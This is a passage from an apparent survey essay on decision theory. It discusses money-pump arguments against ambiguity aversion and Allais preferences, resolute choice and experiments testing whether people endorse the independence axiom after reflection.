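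In *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, Hill (2020) argues that the conflict depends on what people expect to learn. An investor in a drug company might expect to hear only whether a trial went badly, or she might expect a full report, a partial one or nothing. Her plan has to cover every report she considers possible, so her preference now need not match her preference after a particular report. On Hill's account, people refuse information only if accepting it would compromise other information they expected to get. This account helps in many realistic cases but not with the urn, where the agent knows exactly what news is coming. Hill shows that an agent who expects only that news, and is dynamically consistent in his sense, won't have Ellsberg's preferences to begin with.

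### Elga and Gustafsson's pump

Ellsberg denied that ambiguity aversion would lead people to choose dominated options. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had shown that it could lead naive agents to do so, but they accepted that sophisticated agents would avoid such choices. Elga and Gustafsson argue that it can lead sophisticated agents to choose dominated options too, and their proof doesn't assume maxmin or any other particular theory.

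Let H be a clear proposition, such as "the ball from the known urn is red", and let U be a more ambiguous one, such as "the ball from the unknown urn is red". An agent is ambiguity-averse if, for some pair of prizes, they prefer a bet on H to a bet on U and also prefer a bet against H to a bet against U. An agent with the reverse preferences is ambiguity-seeking. The proof covers both attitudes, which Elga and Gustafsson group under the term "ambiguity sensitivity".

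The proof assumes that the agent has complete and transitive preferences before and after learning anything. It also assumes Learning Elimination: once the agent has learned something, only payoffs that are still possible affect how they compare two bets. If you know that the winning number in a lottery is 5 or 18, you needn't check what your ticket would have paid on 7. Learning Elimination differs from the sure-thing principle, which restricts preferences before the agent learns anything. Maxmin and Buchak's theory allow violations of the sure-thing principle but are compatible with Learning Elimination.

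Now suppose the agent will learn whether H and U have the same truth value. For the urns, which hold only red and black balls, this means learning whether the two balls are the same color.

| | Both red | Both black | Known red, unknown black | Known black, unknown red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on H | Win | Lose | Win | Lose |
| Bet on U | Win | Lose | Lose | Win |
| Bet against H | Lose | Win | Lose | Win |
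| Bet against U | Lose | Win | Win | Lose |

If the balls match, a bet on H pays the same as a bet on U, so the agent is indifferent between them. They are also indifferent between the two bets against. If the balls differ, a bet on H pays the same as a bet against U, and a bet on U pays the same as a bet against H. That leaves two cases for an agent who learns that the balls differ:

- They find the bet on U at least as good as the bet on H. They then know in advance that neither piece of news would leave them preferring the bet on H, although they prefer it now.
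- They prefer the bet on H to the bet on U. Since the payoffs are the same, they also prefer the bet against U to the bet against H. They then know in advance that neither piece of news would leave them preferring the bet against H, although they prefer it now.

In both cases the agent can predict that one of their present preferences will disappear whatever they learn. They can't avoid this by treating a match or a mismatch as negligible. If they ignored the possibility of a mismatch, for example, they would already be indifferent between the bets on H and U.

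As a numerical example of the pump, suppose a maxmin agent thinks that between 30 and 70 of the 100 balls in the unknown urn are red. A $100 bet on H is worth $50 to them, and a $100 bet on U is worth $30. If they learn that the balls match, the known ball is red exactly when the unknown one is, so its chance of being red is now between 30% and 70%. If they learn that the balls differ, the known ball is red exactly when the unknown one is black, which gives the same range. In both cases, each bet is now worth $30 to them.

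The agent starts with a bet on H that carries a $1 charge. They can pay another dollar now to commit to keeping the bet. If they refuse, they will hear whether the balls match and can then exchange their bet for a bet on U with no charge. They foresee that they would make the exchange, because the bet on U would then be worth $30 to them and the bet on H only $29 after the charge. At present, a bet on U is worth only $30 to them, while the bet on H is worth $48 after $2 in charges, so they pay the extra dollar. But they could have refused both offers and kept the bet on H with only the first $1 charge.

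Naive agents lose a dollar in a similar sequence of trades, whatever the balls turn out to be. They start with a bet on U with a $1 bonus, exchange it for the bet on H with a $1 charge, and after the news exchange that for a bet on U with no bonus.

Earlier proofs needed assumptions that the new proof drops. Teddy Seidenfeld's 1988 proof used lotteries with externally fixed odds and assumed that agents expect to choose rationally even after making an irrational choice. Elga and Gustafsson require agents to predict their own choices, but only at points they could reach rationally. In 1993 Epstein and Michel Le Breton proved that ambiguity-averse agents violate dynamic consistency, but they assumed most of Savage's axioms, including the axiom that the size of the prize doesn't affect which event a person would rather bet on.

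However, this money pump doesn't work against people who can't compare some options, though Gustafsson argues elsewhere that other pumps do. It also doesn't work against people who use known odds only to break ties, since they would never pay for known odds. Nor does it seem to work against Bradley's agent, who counts chances as part of the outcome, because for that agent the bets on H and U don't offer the same two prizes.

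### What a pump proves

Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that their conclusion requires showing that agents with suitable preferences are safe from pumps, because a weakness that every agent shares would be no argument for expected utility. Hammond's theorem helps because its converse also holds. If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, some rule leads to the preferred consequences in every finite tree. Pumps may still not support the whole theory. In his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson finds compelling pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity.

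The other gap is between being exploitable and being irrational. If the objection to a money pump is that it costs the agent money, its force depends on how often agents encounter one. In Ellsberg's two-urn problem, as Gilboa and colleagues pointed out, the chooser never learns whether the balls would have matched. An ambiguity-averse person would lose money to this pump only if someone revealed that fact and offered the right trades at the right times. The refusal of free information is harder to dismiss because it requires no trader. For example, a patient choosing between treatments might avoid a test for fear of how they would choose after seeing the result.

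A defender of the argument can say that the pump matters because it reveals a fault in the preferences, even if nobody exploits it. But paying to control one's later choices isn't always a fault. Hammond's potential addict might reasonably pay to keep the drug out of reach, and we would blame the future craving for the expense. The ambiguity-averse agent can't offer this excuse, because their tastes stay the same. They know before hearing the news that, whatever it is, they will stop preferring the bet on H, so it is fair to ask why they don't stop preferring it now.

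They can answer that the bet on H has known odds now and will lose them once they hear whether the balls match. This will satisfy only someone who already thinks known odds are worth paying for, so the pump counts against their preferences but doesn't settle the dispute. The pump also doesn't determine what the agent should give up. The agent could drop the initial preference or change the later one. McClennen's policy of resolute choice recommends a third option, which is to keep the initial preference and stop choosing only by what lies ahead.

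## Resolute choice and keeping to a plan

In Raiffa's two-stage version of the Allais problem, people with Allais preferences lose money only because they expect to abandon their plans. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, Edward McClennen (1990) argued that they can carry out those plans instead. A resolute agent considers the whole decision tree at the start, picks the plan that leads to the gamble they like best, and follows it even at a point where they would choose differently if the problem had begun there.

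The agent who follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² settled for $995,000. A resolute version of this agent declines the $995,000, plans to take the sure million at 9:05, and then takes it, although they would take the risk if they faced that choice as a fresh problem. They end up with $1 million whichever ticket is drawn. If the fixed prize is nothing, they plan to take the risk and do so. They have faced Gambles 1 and 4, as they wanted, and have lost nothing.

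Thoma's *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* describes an agent, Frieda, with the opposite difficulty. She has Allais preferences, but at 9:05 she would rather have the sure million whatever the fixed prize was. When the fixed prize is nothing, she therefore expects to break her plan for Gamble 4, and she will pay a small fee at the start, say $100, to bind herself to it. Whichever ticket comes up, she has $100 less than if she had been resolute, refusing to pay and taking the risk anyway.

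### McClennen's pragmatic argument

Lotito describes an example that McClennen used to compare resolute agents with naive and sophisticated ones. At the start, an agent can accept a fallback gamble that pays $2,401 with a 34% chance and $1 otherwise. If they decline it, they have a 66% chance of getting nothing and a 34% chance of getting to choose between a sure $2,400 and a 33/34 chance of $2,500. The agent would take the sure $2,400 if they reached that choice, but at the start they prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to the fallback gamble.

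| Agent | What they do | Gamble they face overall |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Decline the fallback, then take the sure $2,400 | 34% chance of $2,400, otherwise nothing |
| Sophisticated | Accept the fallback | 34% chance of $2,401, otherwise $1 |
| Resolute | Decline the fallback, then take the risk | 33% chance of $2,500, otherwise nothing |

At the start, all three agents rank the resolute agent's gamble highest and the naive agent's lowest. Each gives up something that defenders of expected utility want to keep. The naive agent doesn't carry out their plan. The sophisticated agent rejects a plan that they would accept if they could commit to it in advance. The resolute agent judges the last two options differently than they would in a new problem.

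McClennen judged ways of planning by the test used in money-pump arguments, which is whether agents do badly by their own standards. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains that he thought a resolute agent could defend the plan both when making it and when acting on it, because planning saves resources that the agent values at both times. At both 8:55 and 9:05, Frieda would rather have the extra $100.

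Frieda's case supports McClennen better than the table does. The resolute agent in the table does better only by the ranking they had at the start, whereas Frieda's fee costs her $100 on every ticket. But by 9:05 a resolute Frieda has already saved the $100, and she could still take the sure million without losing it. McClennen's argument shows that there is a benefit in being someone who can make such a plan and be relied on to keep it, but it doesn't yet show that Frieda has a reason to keep the plan when the time comes.

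### Resolve without ropes or penalties

People often keep to plans by changing their later options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of a worker who joins a retirement scheme with a penalty for early withdrawals. The penalty makes breaking the plan less attractive. Odysseus made breaking his plan impossible by having his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. A resolute agent keeps to her plan without doing either, so at 9:05 Frieda can still take the million without penalty.

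Frieda keeps to her plan deliberately, not from habit. A person acting from habit may never consider an alternative, but McClennen's agent sees that they would choose differently if they faced the choice as a new problem, and still keeps to the plan. Frieda can be resolute and still respond to surprises. If she learned that the organizers couldn't pay the $5 million, she could drop the plan. The news that one of tickets 90 to 100 has come up is different, because she made the plan for that event.

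### Machina and the risk already borne

Machina arrives at the same choices without asking anyone to overrule a judgment. He thinks an agent's preferences at 9:05 should already reflect the risks they have run. Let V be the value the agent puts on a gamble, and let B be the 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. If the fixed prize was $1 million, the agent at 9:05 compares

V(89% chance of $1 million, 11% chance of $1 million) with V(89% chance of $1 million, 11% chance of B),

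even though they now know that the 89% chance didn't come off. These are Gambles 1 and 2, so an agent with Allais preferences takes the million. If the fixed prize was nothing, the comparison is between Gambles 3 and 4, and the agent takes the risk. Machina describes a risk that someone has borne as "gone in the sense of having been consumed", and denies that this makes it irrelevant.

Lotito treats McClennen's and Machina's approaches as substantially equivalent, but they require the agent to remember different things. Suppose that by 9:05 the agent has forgotten whether the fixed prize was a million or nothing. A resolute agent needs to remember only what they planned. Machina's agent knows what each option pays but still can't work out which one they prefer. It is also unclear how far back Machina's agent should look, since they ran a risk when they drove to the draw and others when they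 chose a career. Nobody could keep track of all these risks, but if only those since 8:55 count, Machina needs a reason for starting there. McClennen can say that the relevant risks are those the plan covered, though this gives no guidance to someone who never made a plan.

A further question is why a past risk should matter at all. The mother who tossed a coin can point to the chance her son had. Bradley and Stefánsson find no similar reason in the Allais tree, where taking the million at 9:05 removes all the remaining risk. They would instead give up the assumption that a plan carried out in stages must be ranked the same as a single gamble with the same odds. On their view, a person can prefer Gamble 4 in a one-off choice and still plan from the beginning to take the million when the choice comes after the draw. This person has no conflict to resolve and no reason to pay Frieda's fee.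 The drawback is that their preference between two sets of odds depends on when they choose.

Bradley and Stefánsson also think resolve fits badly with ambiguity aversion. The agent with the contract on white planned to bet on black because that plan had known odds. After learning that the ball isn't white, a resolute agent still bets on black and so avoids the naive agent's losses, but keeping to the plan no longer gives them the known odds they wanted.

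### Plans whose reasons have lapsed

The philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a puzzle in which a billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You would receive the money before the time came to drink, and you would keep it whether or not you drank. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier hold that if you did well to adopt the plan, rationality requires you to drink. They think a rational person deliberates in the way that serves them best overall, even when this leads to an act that doesn't serve them best. Many people find this absurd, because by the afternoon drinking brings only a day of illness.

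In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson makes a similar objection to resolve in general. An agent adopts a plan because it leads to something better than the alternatives available at the time. When they later have to act, they may prefer the alternative they then face to carrying on. The reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply, and merely having adopted it isn't a new reason to follow it.

The toxin is a harder case for McClennen than the Allais tree. Drinking it is certain to leave you worse off, while Frieda has ten chances in eleven of winning $5 million if she keeps to her plan. So one can refuse to drink and still think Frieda may take the risk.

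Michael Bratman, another philosopher of planning, gives a different reason to keep to a plan, which is that people should avoid changes they will later regret. That is good advice for someone who keeps putting off saving for retirement. It helps Frieda less, because if she takes the risk and the ticket is number 100, she will have nothing and may well regret having kept to her plan. In later work Bratman also moved away from the idea that resolve means acting against one's present preferences, and suggested that a rational planner may be under pressure to change those preferences.

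Gustafsson thinks this suggestion concedes the argument. If an agent has to replace their preferences to avoid losing money, the original preferences still look irrational. He also points out that changing one's preferences at 8:55, or making oneself unable to deviate, is an extra option that belongs in the decision tree. In a tree where that option is missing or costs too much, the agent faces the original problem again.

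That leaves an agent who still prefers the million at 9:05 but takes the risk anyway. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because an agent's preferences over gambles and outcomes should already reflect everything they care about. If Frieda prefers the million all things considered, he sees nothing left to justify taking the risk.

### Thoma's dilemma

Thoma replies that this objection depends on whether Frieda's ends include her attitudes to gambles or only her attitudes to outcomes. A critic who says that she does badly by her own standards has to specify which.

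Suppose first that her attitudes to gambles count. If only the gambles still open to her are relevant, she should take the million at 9:05, because she most prefers it then. This departs from what she preferred at 8:55, but by this standard her earlier ranking no longer matters. If the gambles she faced at the start are the relevant ones, as Machina's view suggests, she should take the risk, even though she would now rather have the million. Hammond's argument requires her to satisfy both standards at once. If both sets of attitudes are among her ends, her ends conflict and she must compromise between them, as people often do, but this doesn't require her to give up either preference.

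If attitudes to gambles can be ends in themselves, even a sure loss, such as the $100 fee a critic might point to, isn't always a failure. Someone might want certainty so much that they prefer a guaranteed outcome to a gamble that would turn out better in every state. If that desire is one of their ends, taking the guarantee serves it. Critics then can't defend the sure-thing principle, or even the principle of dominance, which Buchak and most other rivals of expected utility accept.

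If only outcomes count, paying the fee is a real failure, because it leaves Frieda with less money whichever ticket comes up. But in that case she need not follow her preferences between gambles. Thoma imagines a Cookie Monster who cares only about how many cookies it eats and can have 40 for certain or toss a coin for 100. Neither option clearly serves its desire for cookies better, so either seems permissible, though giving up 99 cookies for the same toss would not be. By the same reasoning, Frieda may take the risk at 9:05 despite preferring the million, because her only end is money and the risk is a reasonable way to pursue it. She can therefore avoid the sure loss by refusing to pay the fee and taking the risk. She could also avoid it by refusing to pay and then taking the million, though that would go against her preference at 8:55.

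The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argues that the first of these paths isn't available to Frieda, because she can foresee that she will take the million. Thoma answers that she will take it only if she insists on following the preference she has at 9:05. If outcomes are the only ends, rationality doesn't require her to do so.

Thoma concludes that neither standard shows both that Frieda has done something irrational and that she must change her preferences to avoid it. This also answers Gustafsson, who treats a preference between gambles as final when an agent acts. A defender of expected utility could still reply that the average is the only sensible guide for someone who cares only about outcomes, but that would need a separate argument, because money pumps don't establish it.

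### Whether resolve lasts

But if only outcomes are ends, Frieda's preference for Gamble 4 at 8:55 has no more authority than her preference for the million at 9:05. She is permitted to be resolute but not required to be, and Thoma accepts that preferences satisfying the sure-thing principle would protect her just as well. Those preferences wouldn't change between 8:55 and 9:05, so she wouldn't need resolve to keep to her plan.

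She might have a firmer reason to keep to the plan if she cared about the plan itself. At 9:05 her options would then be "the million, having broken my plan" and "the risk, as planned", and she would prefer the second. But once the outcomes include her plan, she may no longer violate independence, since an expected utility maximizer could also value keeping to a plan. Gustafsson argues that once the reasons for a plan no longer hold, it is irrational to value keeping to it for its own sake. He says the same of a desire not to fall for a money pump, because once an agent can no longer have something for free, the lost opportunity is a sunk cost.

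Resolve is more stable when a past event still gives the agent a reason to keep to a plan. Rabinowicz's *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995) describes a policy of "wise choice", in which agents foresee their later choices but can also adjust their preferences to the plan they have chosen. Bradley and Stefánsson think this fits the mother, who can foresee that she will honour her coin toss. In the Allais tree, no past event gives the agent a comparable reason to keep to her plan.

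*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on a forum about decision theory and AI, argues that resolute agents may be the most stable under reflection. It connects them with updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy for every situation at once and still cares about possibilities after learning that they didn't occur. The essay quotes a 2022 comment by Scott Garrabrant that every argument for utility he knew of assumes that agents stop caring about such possibilities.

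An agent of this kind has no wish at 8:55 to change how it will choose at 9:05, so it wouldn't pay Frieda's fee. But this only shows that its plan is stable as judged at 8:55. If Frieda reconsiders at 9:05, she may ask why a prize she can no longer win should affect her choice. According to the theory, it should because she should still be choosing for all the tickets, which is what she has begun to doubt. Choosing a whole policy at once also doesn't determine how to rank policies. An agent could rank them by expected utility, and then it would never make the Allais choices over sums of money.

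## What people choose after hearing the arguments

People with Allais preferences can answer the arguments about money pumps and plans, but each answer has a drawback. Gilboa's test of rationality depends on whether they would still want those preferences after hearing the arguments, which is a question for experiment. Since the 1960s, experimenters have shown people the axioms, the case for and against them, or their own inconsistent choices, and then let them choose again. Most of these experiments use a plain statement of an axiom or Savage's argument about the shared lottery tickets, not money pumps.

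### The first experiments

In 1968 MacCrimmon tested business people on five postulates of decision theory, one of them with a version of the Allais problem. According to Mongin, the subjects made their choices and then read two written answers, supposedly by other people. One answer followed the postulate and gave the case for it, and the other gave Allais's choices and defended them by appealing to certainty. The subjects wrote down which answer they preferred and why. MacCrimmon then interviewed them to check that they had understood and to discuss their reasons. By the end, their choices had shifted toward the postulate.

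MacCrimmon's study comes close to a test of reflective endorsement, because the subjects heard both sides and someone checked that they understood the arguments. But an interviewer who explains an axiom can easily and unintentionally persuade people to accept it. MacCrimmon also didn't report how many of those who shifted ended up with choices that matched their stated reasons. In 1974 Moskowitz had subjects discuss the problem with each other instead. Choices again moved toward expected utility, though a significant share of the subjects kept to Allais's pattern.

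In the same year, Slovic and Tversky ran a study with no conversation. Their 29 subjects made hypothetical choices, read an argument against the pair they had chosen, and chose again. The second time, 17 of the 29 made Allais's choices. Some of the 17 may have obeyed the axiom at first and then read only Allais's argument, so we can't tell from this figure how many people read Savage's argument and rejected it.

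In a second experiment, Slovic and Tversky had other subjects rate the two arguments before making any choices. They tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but their subsequent choices were mostly consistent with expected utility theory.

In 1979, MacCrimmon and Larsson asked 19 subjects to rate their agreement with general rules of choice from 0 to 10. On average, the subjects agreed more with a rule of preferring certainty than with rules such as independence, but they rated both highly. In common-ratio problems, the 12 subjects whose choices clearly conflicted with expected utility also rated the certainty rule notably higher. In problems like Allais's original one, there was no clear connection between ratings and choices.

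### Letting an axiom choose

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, showed 110 subjects, mainly students at Ohio State University, a series of rules in which coloured circles stood for unspecified lotteries. For each rule, subjects could either have it determine a choice or make that choice themselves. For example, someone who adopted transitivity and chose A over B and B over C would automatically receive A rather than C. Any of these decisions might determine what a subject earned, so subjects had a financial reason to think about which rules they wanted to follow.

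Six of the rules were axioms. Besides independence, transitivity and stochastic dominance, they included these three:

- Irrelevant alternatives: if you choose A from A, B and C, you choose A from A and B.
- Consistency: if you choose A over B once, you always do.
- Branch independence: if two mixtures share a part, replacing that part with something else in both doesn't change which one you choose.

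Six more rules were the opposites of the axioms. The opposite of transitivity, for instance, gives C rather than A to someone who chose A over B and B over C. Nielsen and Rehbeck included these control axioms to find out how many people would adopt any rule an experimenter showed them. Subjects adopted the real axioms about 85% of the time and the control axioms about 10%. For independence, the figures were 83% and 14%.

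The subjects then chose between real lotteries, which the experimenters had picked because people often violate the axioms when choosing between them. Of those who had adopted independence, 75% violated it at least once. Across all six axioms, people who had adopted an axiom violated it in 30% of cases and people who hadn't did so in 24%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So whether someone approved of an axiom in the abstract barely predicted whether they would obey it.

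In the last stage, the subjects saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and their own choices. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or do nothing. Across 468 violations of the real axioms, they changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases, gave up the axiom in 13% and left the conflict as it was in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the subjects' own standards, as Savage said of his own choice.

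Some conflicts may have gone unresolved because subjects were tired. Subjects left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time they faced one for a given axiom and 40% the last time. That difference could be due to chance, but the share rose from 33% to 65% in a version where subjects had to pay $1 to choose for themselves and so faced more conflicts.

### Independence and its opposite

The overall figures combine axioms with very different results. Subjects changed their choices in 78% of the conflicts with independence of irrelevant alternatives, but in only 34% of those with the independence axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a simpler online version with 500 people, which tested only the independence axiom and its opposite.

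| Rule violated | Violations | Changed choices to fit the rule | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Its opposite, laboratory | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

In the remaining cases, people made changes but a conflict remained. Online participants were as willing to change their choices to fit an absurd rule as to fit independence. If they had revised toward independence because they saw its merits, they should have revised toward it more often than toward its opposite.

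Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the same data one axiom at a time. The original analysis had treated every violation as a separate observation, although many came from the same people, and had given more weight to axioms with more test questions. Bayle and colleagues instead compared how often each person revised. They found that people revised more often for the real axiom than for its opposite for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, but not reliably for the other four axioms. For independence, they found no such difference in the laboratory or online.

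Some of the control axioms had few adopters, so for several axioms the comparison has little power to detect a difference. The online test of independence was much larger but also imperfect, because people who did badly on questions about the instructions were more likely to adopt the opposite of independence. Confused people might defer to any rule, while others defer to independence for a reason. The control axioms remove the main evidence that people revised out of conviction, but because of these limits they don't show that nobody did.

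Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 people, this time on irrelevant alternatives. People resolved 21% of their violations in favour of the axiom and 7% in favour of its opposite, a smaller difference than in the laboratory but in the same direction. However, 51% had initially adopted the opposite rule, compared with 78% for the axiom. Since half of the subjects adopted a rule that picks the lottery they had just passed over, adopting a rule is weak evidence of agreeing with it.

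### Arguments about a person's own choices

Humphrey and Kruse returned to Slovic and Tversky's method in a 2024 experiment that Bayle and colleagues cite as a sign that people really do reject independence. Their 147 subjects in Osnabrück made two choices of the Allais kind among many others. Each of these two was between a safer and a riskier gamble, laid out as 100 lottery tickets, 75 of which paid the same whichever gamble the subject took. The subjects then saw both answers again beside an argument against them. Those who had obeyed the sure-thing principle read Allais's argument, and those who had violated it read Savage's. Humphrey and Kruse stressed in the instructions that there was no right answer. The subjects then chose again, knowing that any one of their 32 choices might be the one they were paid for.

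The share of people who violated the principle was about 41% both before and after they read an argument, but the direction of the violations changed. At first they were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern (the safer gamble, then the riskier one) and the reverse pattern, which hardly anyone defends. Afterwards, 50 people made Allais's choices and only 11 made the reverse ones.

After reading an argument, 31 people moved from obeying the principle to Allais's choices, and 16 moved the other way. Many more people read Allais's argument than Savage's, so Humphrey and Kruse are mistaken to infer from these counts that Allais's was more persuasive.

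| Argument and starting choices | Readers | Moved to the choices argued for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allais's, to people who had obeyed the principle | 87 | 31 | 36% |
| Savage's, to everyone who had violated it | 60 | 32 | 53% |
| Savage's, to people who had made Allais's choices | 33 to 42 | 16 | 38% to 48% |

The reported totals imply that between 33 and 42 people started with Allais's choices. Savage's argument therefore led a larger share of its readers overall to change their choices, and at least as large a share of those who had started with Allais's.

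The change from an even split to 50 against 11 also has a simpler explanation than the strength of Allais's case. Most people who started with the reverse pattern gave it up after reading Savage's argument, and nobody read an argument for adopting that pattern. Humphrey and Kruse acknowledge that presenting arguments for only two of the patterns can favour this result. Since every subject read an argument, we also can't tell how many would have changed their answers if they had been asked twice without reading one.

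The subjects most relevant to reflective endorsement are the 17 who made Allais's choices, read Savage's argument and then made the same choices again. They were 12% of all subjects, but between 40% and 52% of those who had started with Allais's choices. Nobody checked whether the 17 had understood the argument.

The 31 subjects who switched had read only one side, so it is harder to say that they endorsed their new choices. They may also have wanted to please the experimenter. In a 2022 doctoral thesis, Kruse gave some subjects both arguments and others only the one against their choices, and found that this made no difference to whether they switched, which makes it less likely that subjects switch merely to please. According to Herweg and colleagues, a 2025 study by Humphrey and Kruse also found that people often kept choices that violate the axiom.

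### Who gets to revise

In that later study, Humphrey and Kruse objected that Nielsen and Rehbeck had looked at revisions only by people who adopted an axiom and then violated it. This left out anyone who disliked the axiom from the start, violated it and would have stood by the violation. To include such people, Herweg and colleagues tested 237 subjects in Bonn on stochastic dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a version of consistency that requires people to treat two lotteries alike if they have the same odds. They left out the control axioms, arguing that absurd rules make ordinary ones look good by comparison. They called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules and let everyone reconsider every choice, showing all the choices relevant to an axiom together.

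The subjects adopted the axioms much less often than those in Nielsen and Rehbeck's Ohio experiment. Only 40% adopted branch independence, compared with 82% in Ohio. The absence of absurd rules may explain part of the gap, but the diagrams and wording also differed, so the size of its effect is unknown.

Herweg and colleagues classified a violation as a mistake if the subject eventually accepted the axiom and obeyed it, and as intentional if the subject eventually rejected the axiom and still violated it. About a quarter of the cases fell clearly into one of these two groups, and about 70% of those were intentional. In most of the other cases, the subject had never violated the axiom.

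They then recounted, following Nielsen and Rehbeck in using only the cases in which the subject had adopted the axiom at the start.

| Axiom | Adopted at the start | Intentional share, all subjects | Intentional share, those who had adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 83% | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 68% | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 54% | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 40% | 91% | 63% |

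Leaving out the people who had refused an axiom lowers the intentional share for each axiom by about 30 percentage points, so a good part of the disagreement between the two experiments comes from whom they counted. But the order of the axioms stays nearly the same. People who violated stochastic dominance often took the violation back, as Allais would have expected of rational people. People who violated branch independence, the part of independence at stake in Allais's original problem, seldom did.

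The word "intentional" suggests more thought than the experiment can establish. A subject who refused an axiom at the start, violated it and then changed nothing counts as violating it intentionally, even if they were bored or never understood the diagram. In about 90% of all cases, subjects ended with the same view of the axiom they started with. Herweg and colleagues answer that subjects changed their view of the axiom in 29% of the intentional violations and only 3% of the mistakes, so they weren't all just leaving things alone. But in most of the intentional violations, the subject had still refused the axiom before seeing how it applied to their own choices. And refusing an axiom meant only that the subject preferred to choose for themselves, possibly for reasons unrelated to the axiom.

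The result doesn't seem to depend on how the lotteries were displayed. In the main experiment, the displays made it easy to see what the other lottery would have paid in each state, which might encourage people to avoid regret. Herweg and colleagues gave another 112 subjects the plainer display that Nielsen and Rehbeck had used, and 86% of this group's clear violations of branch independence were still intentional.

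### Independence in small steps

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) considered independence too complicated to put to people as a single principle, so they divided it into six steps. Each step requires the same choice under two descriptions of a decision. Together with transitivity and two axioms they didn't test, completeness and continuity, the six steps imply expected utility theory.

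The decisions were hypothetical investments for retirement. At 35 a person picks a safe or a risky portfolio. The risky one has an even chance of rising or falling, and a person who picks it chooses again between safety and risk at 50. The experimenters presented these decisions in seven ways, including as a single choice at 50, as a full plan made at 35, as a lottery whose prizes are lotteries, and as a simple lottery with the final odds. When a subject chose differently under two neighbouring descriptions, the experimenters showed both answers together and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. The subject could then change either answer, both or neither.

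Of 596 students at Cornell University, 237 came back for a second session two to four weeks later. At the start, these 237 were inconsistent in 22.4% of the cases where they could have been, and by the end of the second session this fell to 8.4%. Inconsistency between compound lotteries and the equivalent simple ones fell from 26.1% to 8.9%. When students kept two conflicting answers, they most often said that the two situations really were different.

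Several of these steps resemble the premises of Hammond's argument, such as the idea that a choice at 50 shouldn't depend on branches of the tree that can no longer be reached. By the end, the students mostly chose in line with these steps, at least when they considered each step separately.

One exception was the step requiring that a choice at 50 not depend on whether the person turned down a safe portfolio at 35. The students violated it 13.9% of the time at the start and 14.2% at the end. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the students may have cared about regret or judged their results against the safe sum they had given up. But the researchers tested one model of the second explanation, and it didn't fit the pattern of choices.

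The experimenters also showed students pairs of answers that already agreed, to see whether people change their answers just because someone asks. Students changed them 1.9% of the time, compared with 46% when the answers conflicted. This rules out aimless switching, but it doesn't measure pressure to be consistent, because a student whose answers already agree feels none. Nielsen and Rehbeck test for that pressure more directly with their absurd rules.

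If the students had been discovering what they really wanted, their answers in the two sessions should have grown more alike. Agreement across sessions rose only slightly, from 68.1% of answers before any reconsideration to 72.2% after it. The rise was similar among students who faced the same sums in both sessions, from 72.5% to 77.7%. Reconsidering removed most of the inconsistencies within a session but did not make the students' attitudes to risk much more stable.

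The experiment is also less relevant to the Allais choices than its results suggest. It used only hypothetical money, and its only probabilities other than certainty were 25% and 50%. It therefore never offered the choice that makes Gamble 1 attractive, between a sure prize and a gamble with a 1% risk of winning nothing. A person can also accept each of six small steps but reject the conclusion that follows from them, either because they didn't notice that it follows or because one step seemed more reasonable than it was.

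### Agreement and understanding

People may give in to an argument because it seems to come from an authority. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to avoid this by having subjects pick the rules themselves. Humphrey and Kruse presented the two arguments as the views of some economists, and they take the arguments' unequal effects as a sign that people weren't just agreeing, since both arguments should then have moved the same share of readers. But the people who read Savage's argument had violated the principle, many of them probably by accident, and people who choose by accident are more likely to choose differently the next time, whatever they read.

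People may approve an abstract diagram of independence without seeing that it forbids the choices they are about to make, and may later keep those choices because they still can't see the conflict. Bayle and colleagues suggest this is why subjects corrected violations of transitivity but not of independence, which involves mixtures of lotteries and is therefore harder to think about. But elsewhere in the paper they say that people who violate independence are rejecting it as a standard. Only this second explanation supports Allais, and the laboratory figures don't favour it, because subjects gave up independence in just 16% of conflicts and left both the axiom and their choices unchanged in 47%.

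About half of the people who made Allais's choices kept them after reading arguments about particular tickets, which are easier to follow than abstract diagrams. This makes it harder to attribute all such persistence to people not understanding the diagrams, though reading a short text on a screen doesn't guarantee understanding either.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment also included questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, which psychologists use to measure how readily someone stops to think. Some participants had adopted the independence axiom and then violated it. Among those with below-average scores on these questions, 36% changed their choices to fit the axiom and 17% gave it up. Among those with above-average scores, 27% changed their choices and 30% gave up the axiom. People who gave up the axiom took an average of 41 seconds to make their first click, compared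 with 28 for those who changed their choices. These are correlations, and the slower group may have been confused rather than thoughtful. Still, the higher scorers sided with the axiom less often than the lower scorers, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a readiness to reflect drew people toward independence.

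## Experience, group discussion, high stakes and expertise

People who change a choice after reading an argument may only be deferring to whoever wrote it. Experimenters can avoid this by giving people practice, or a partner to talk to, without telling them what decision theory recommends. If departures from expected utility are slips, they should become rarer as people get used to the task, talk it over, play for more money or bet on things they know about.

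### Fifteen rounds of Allais choices

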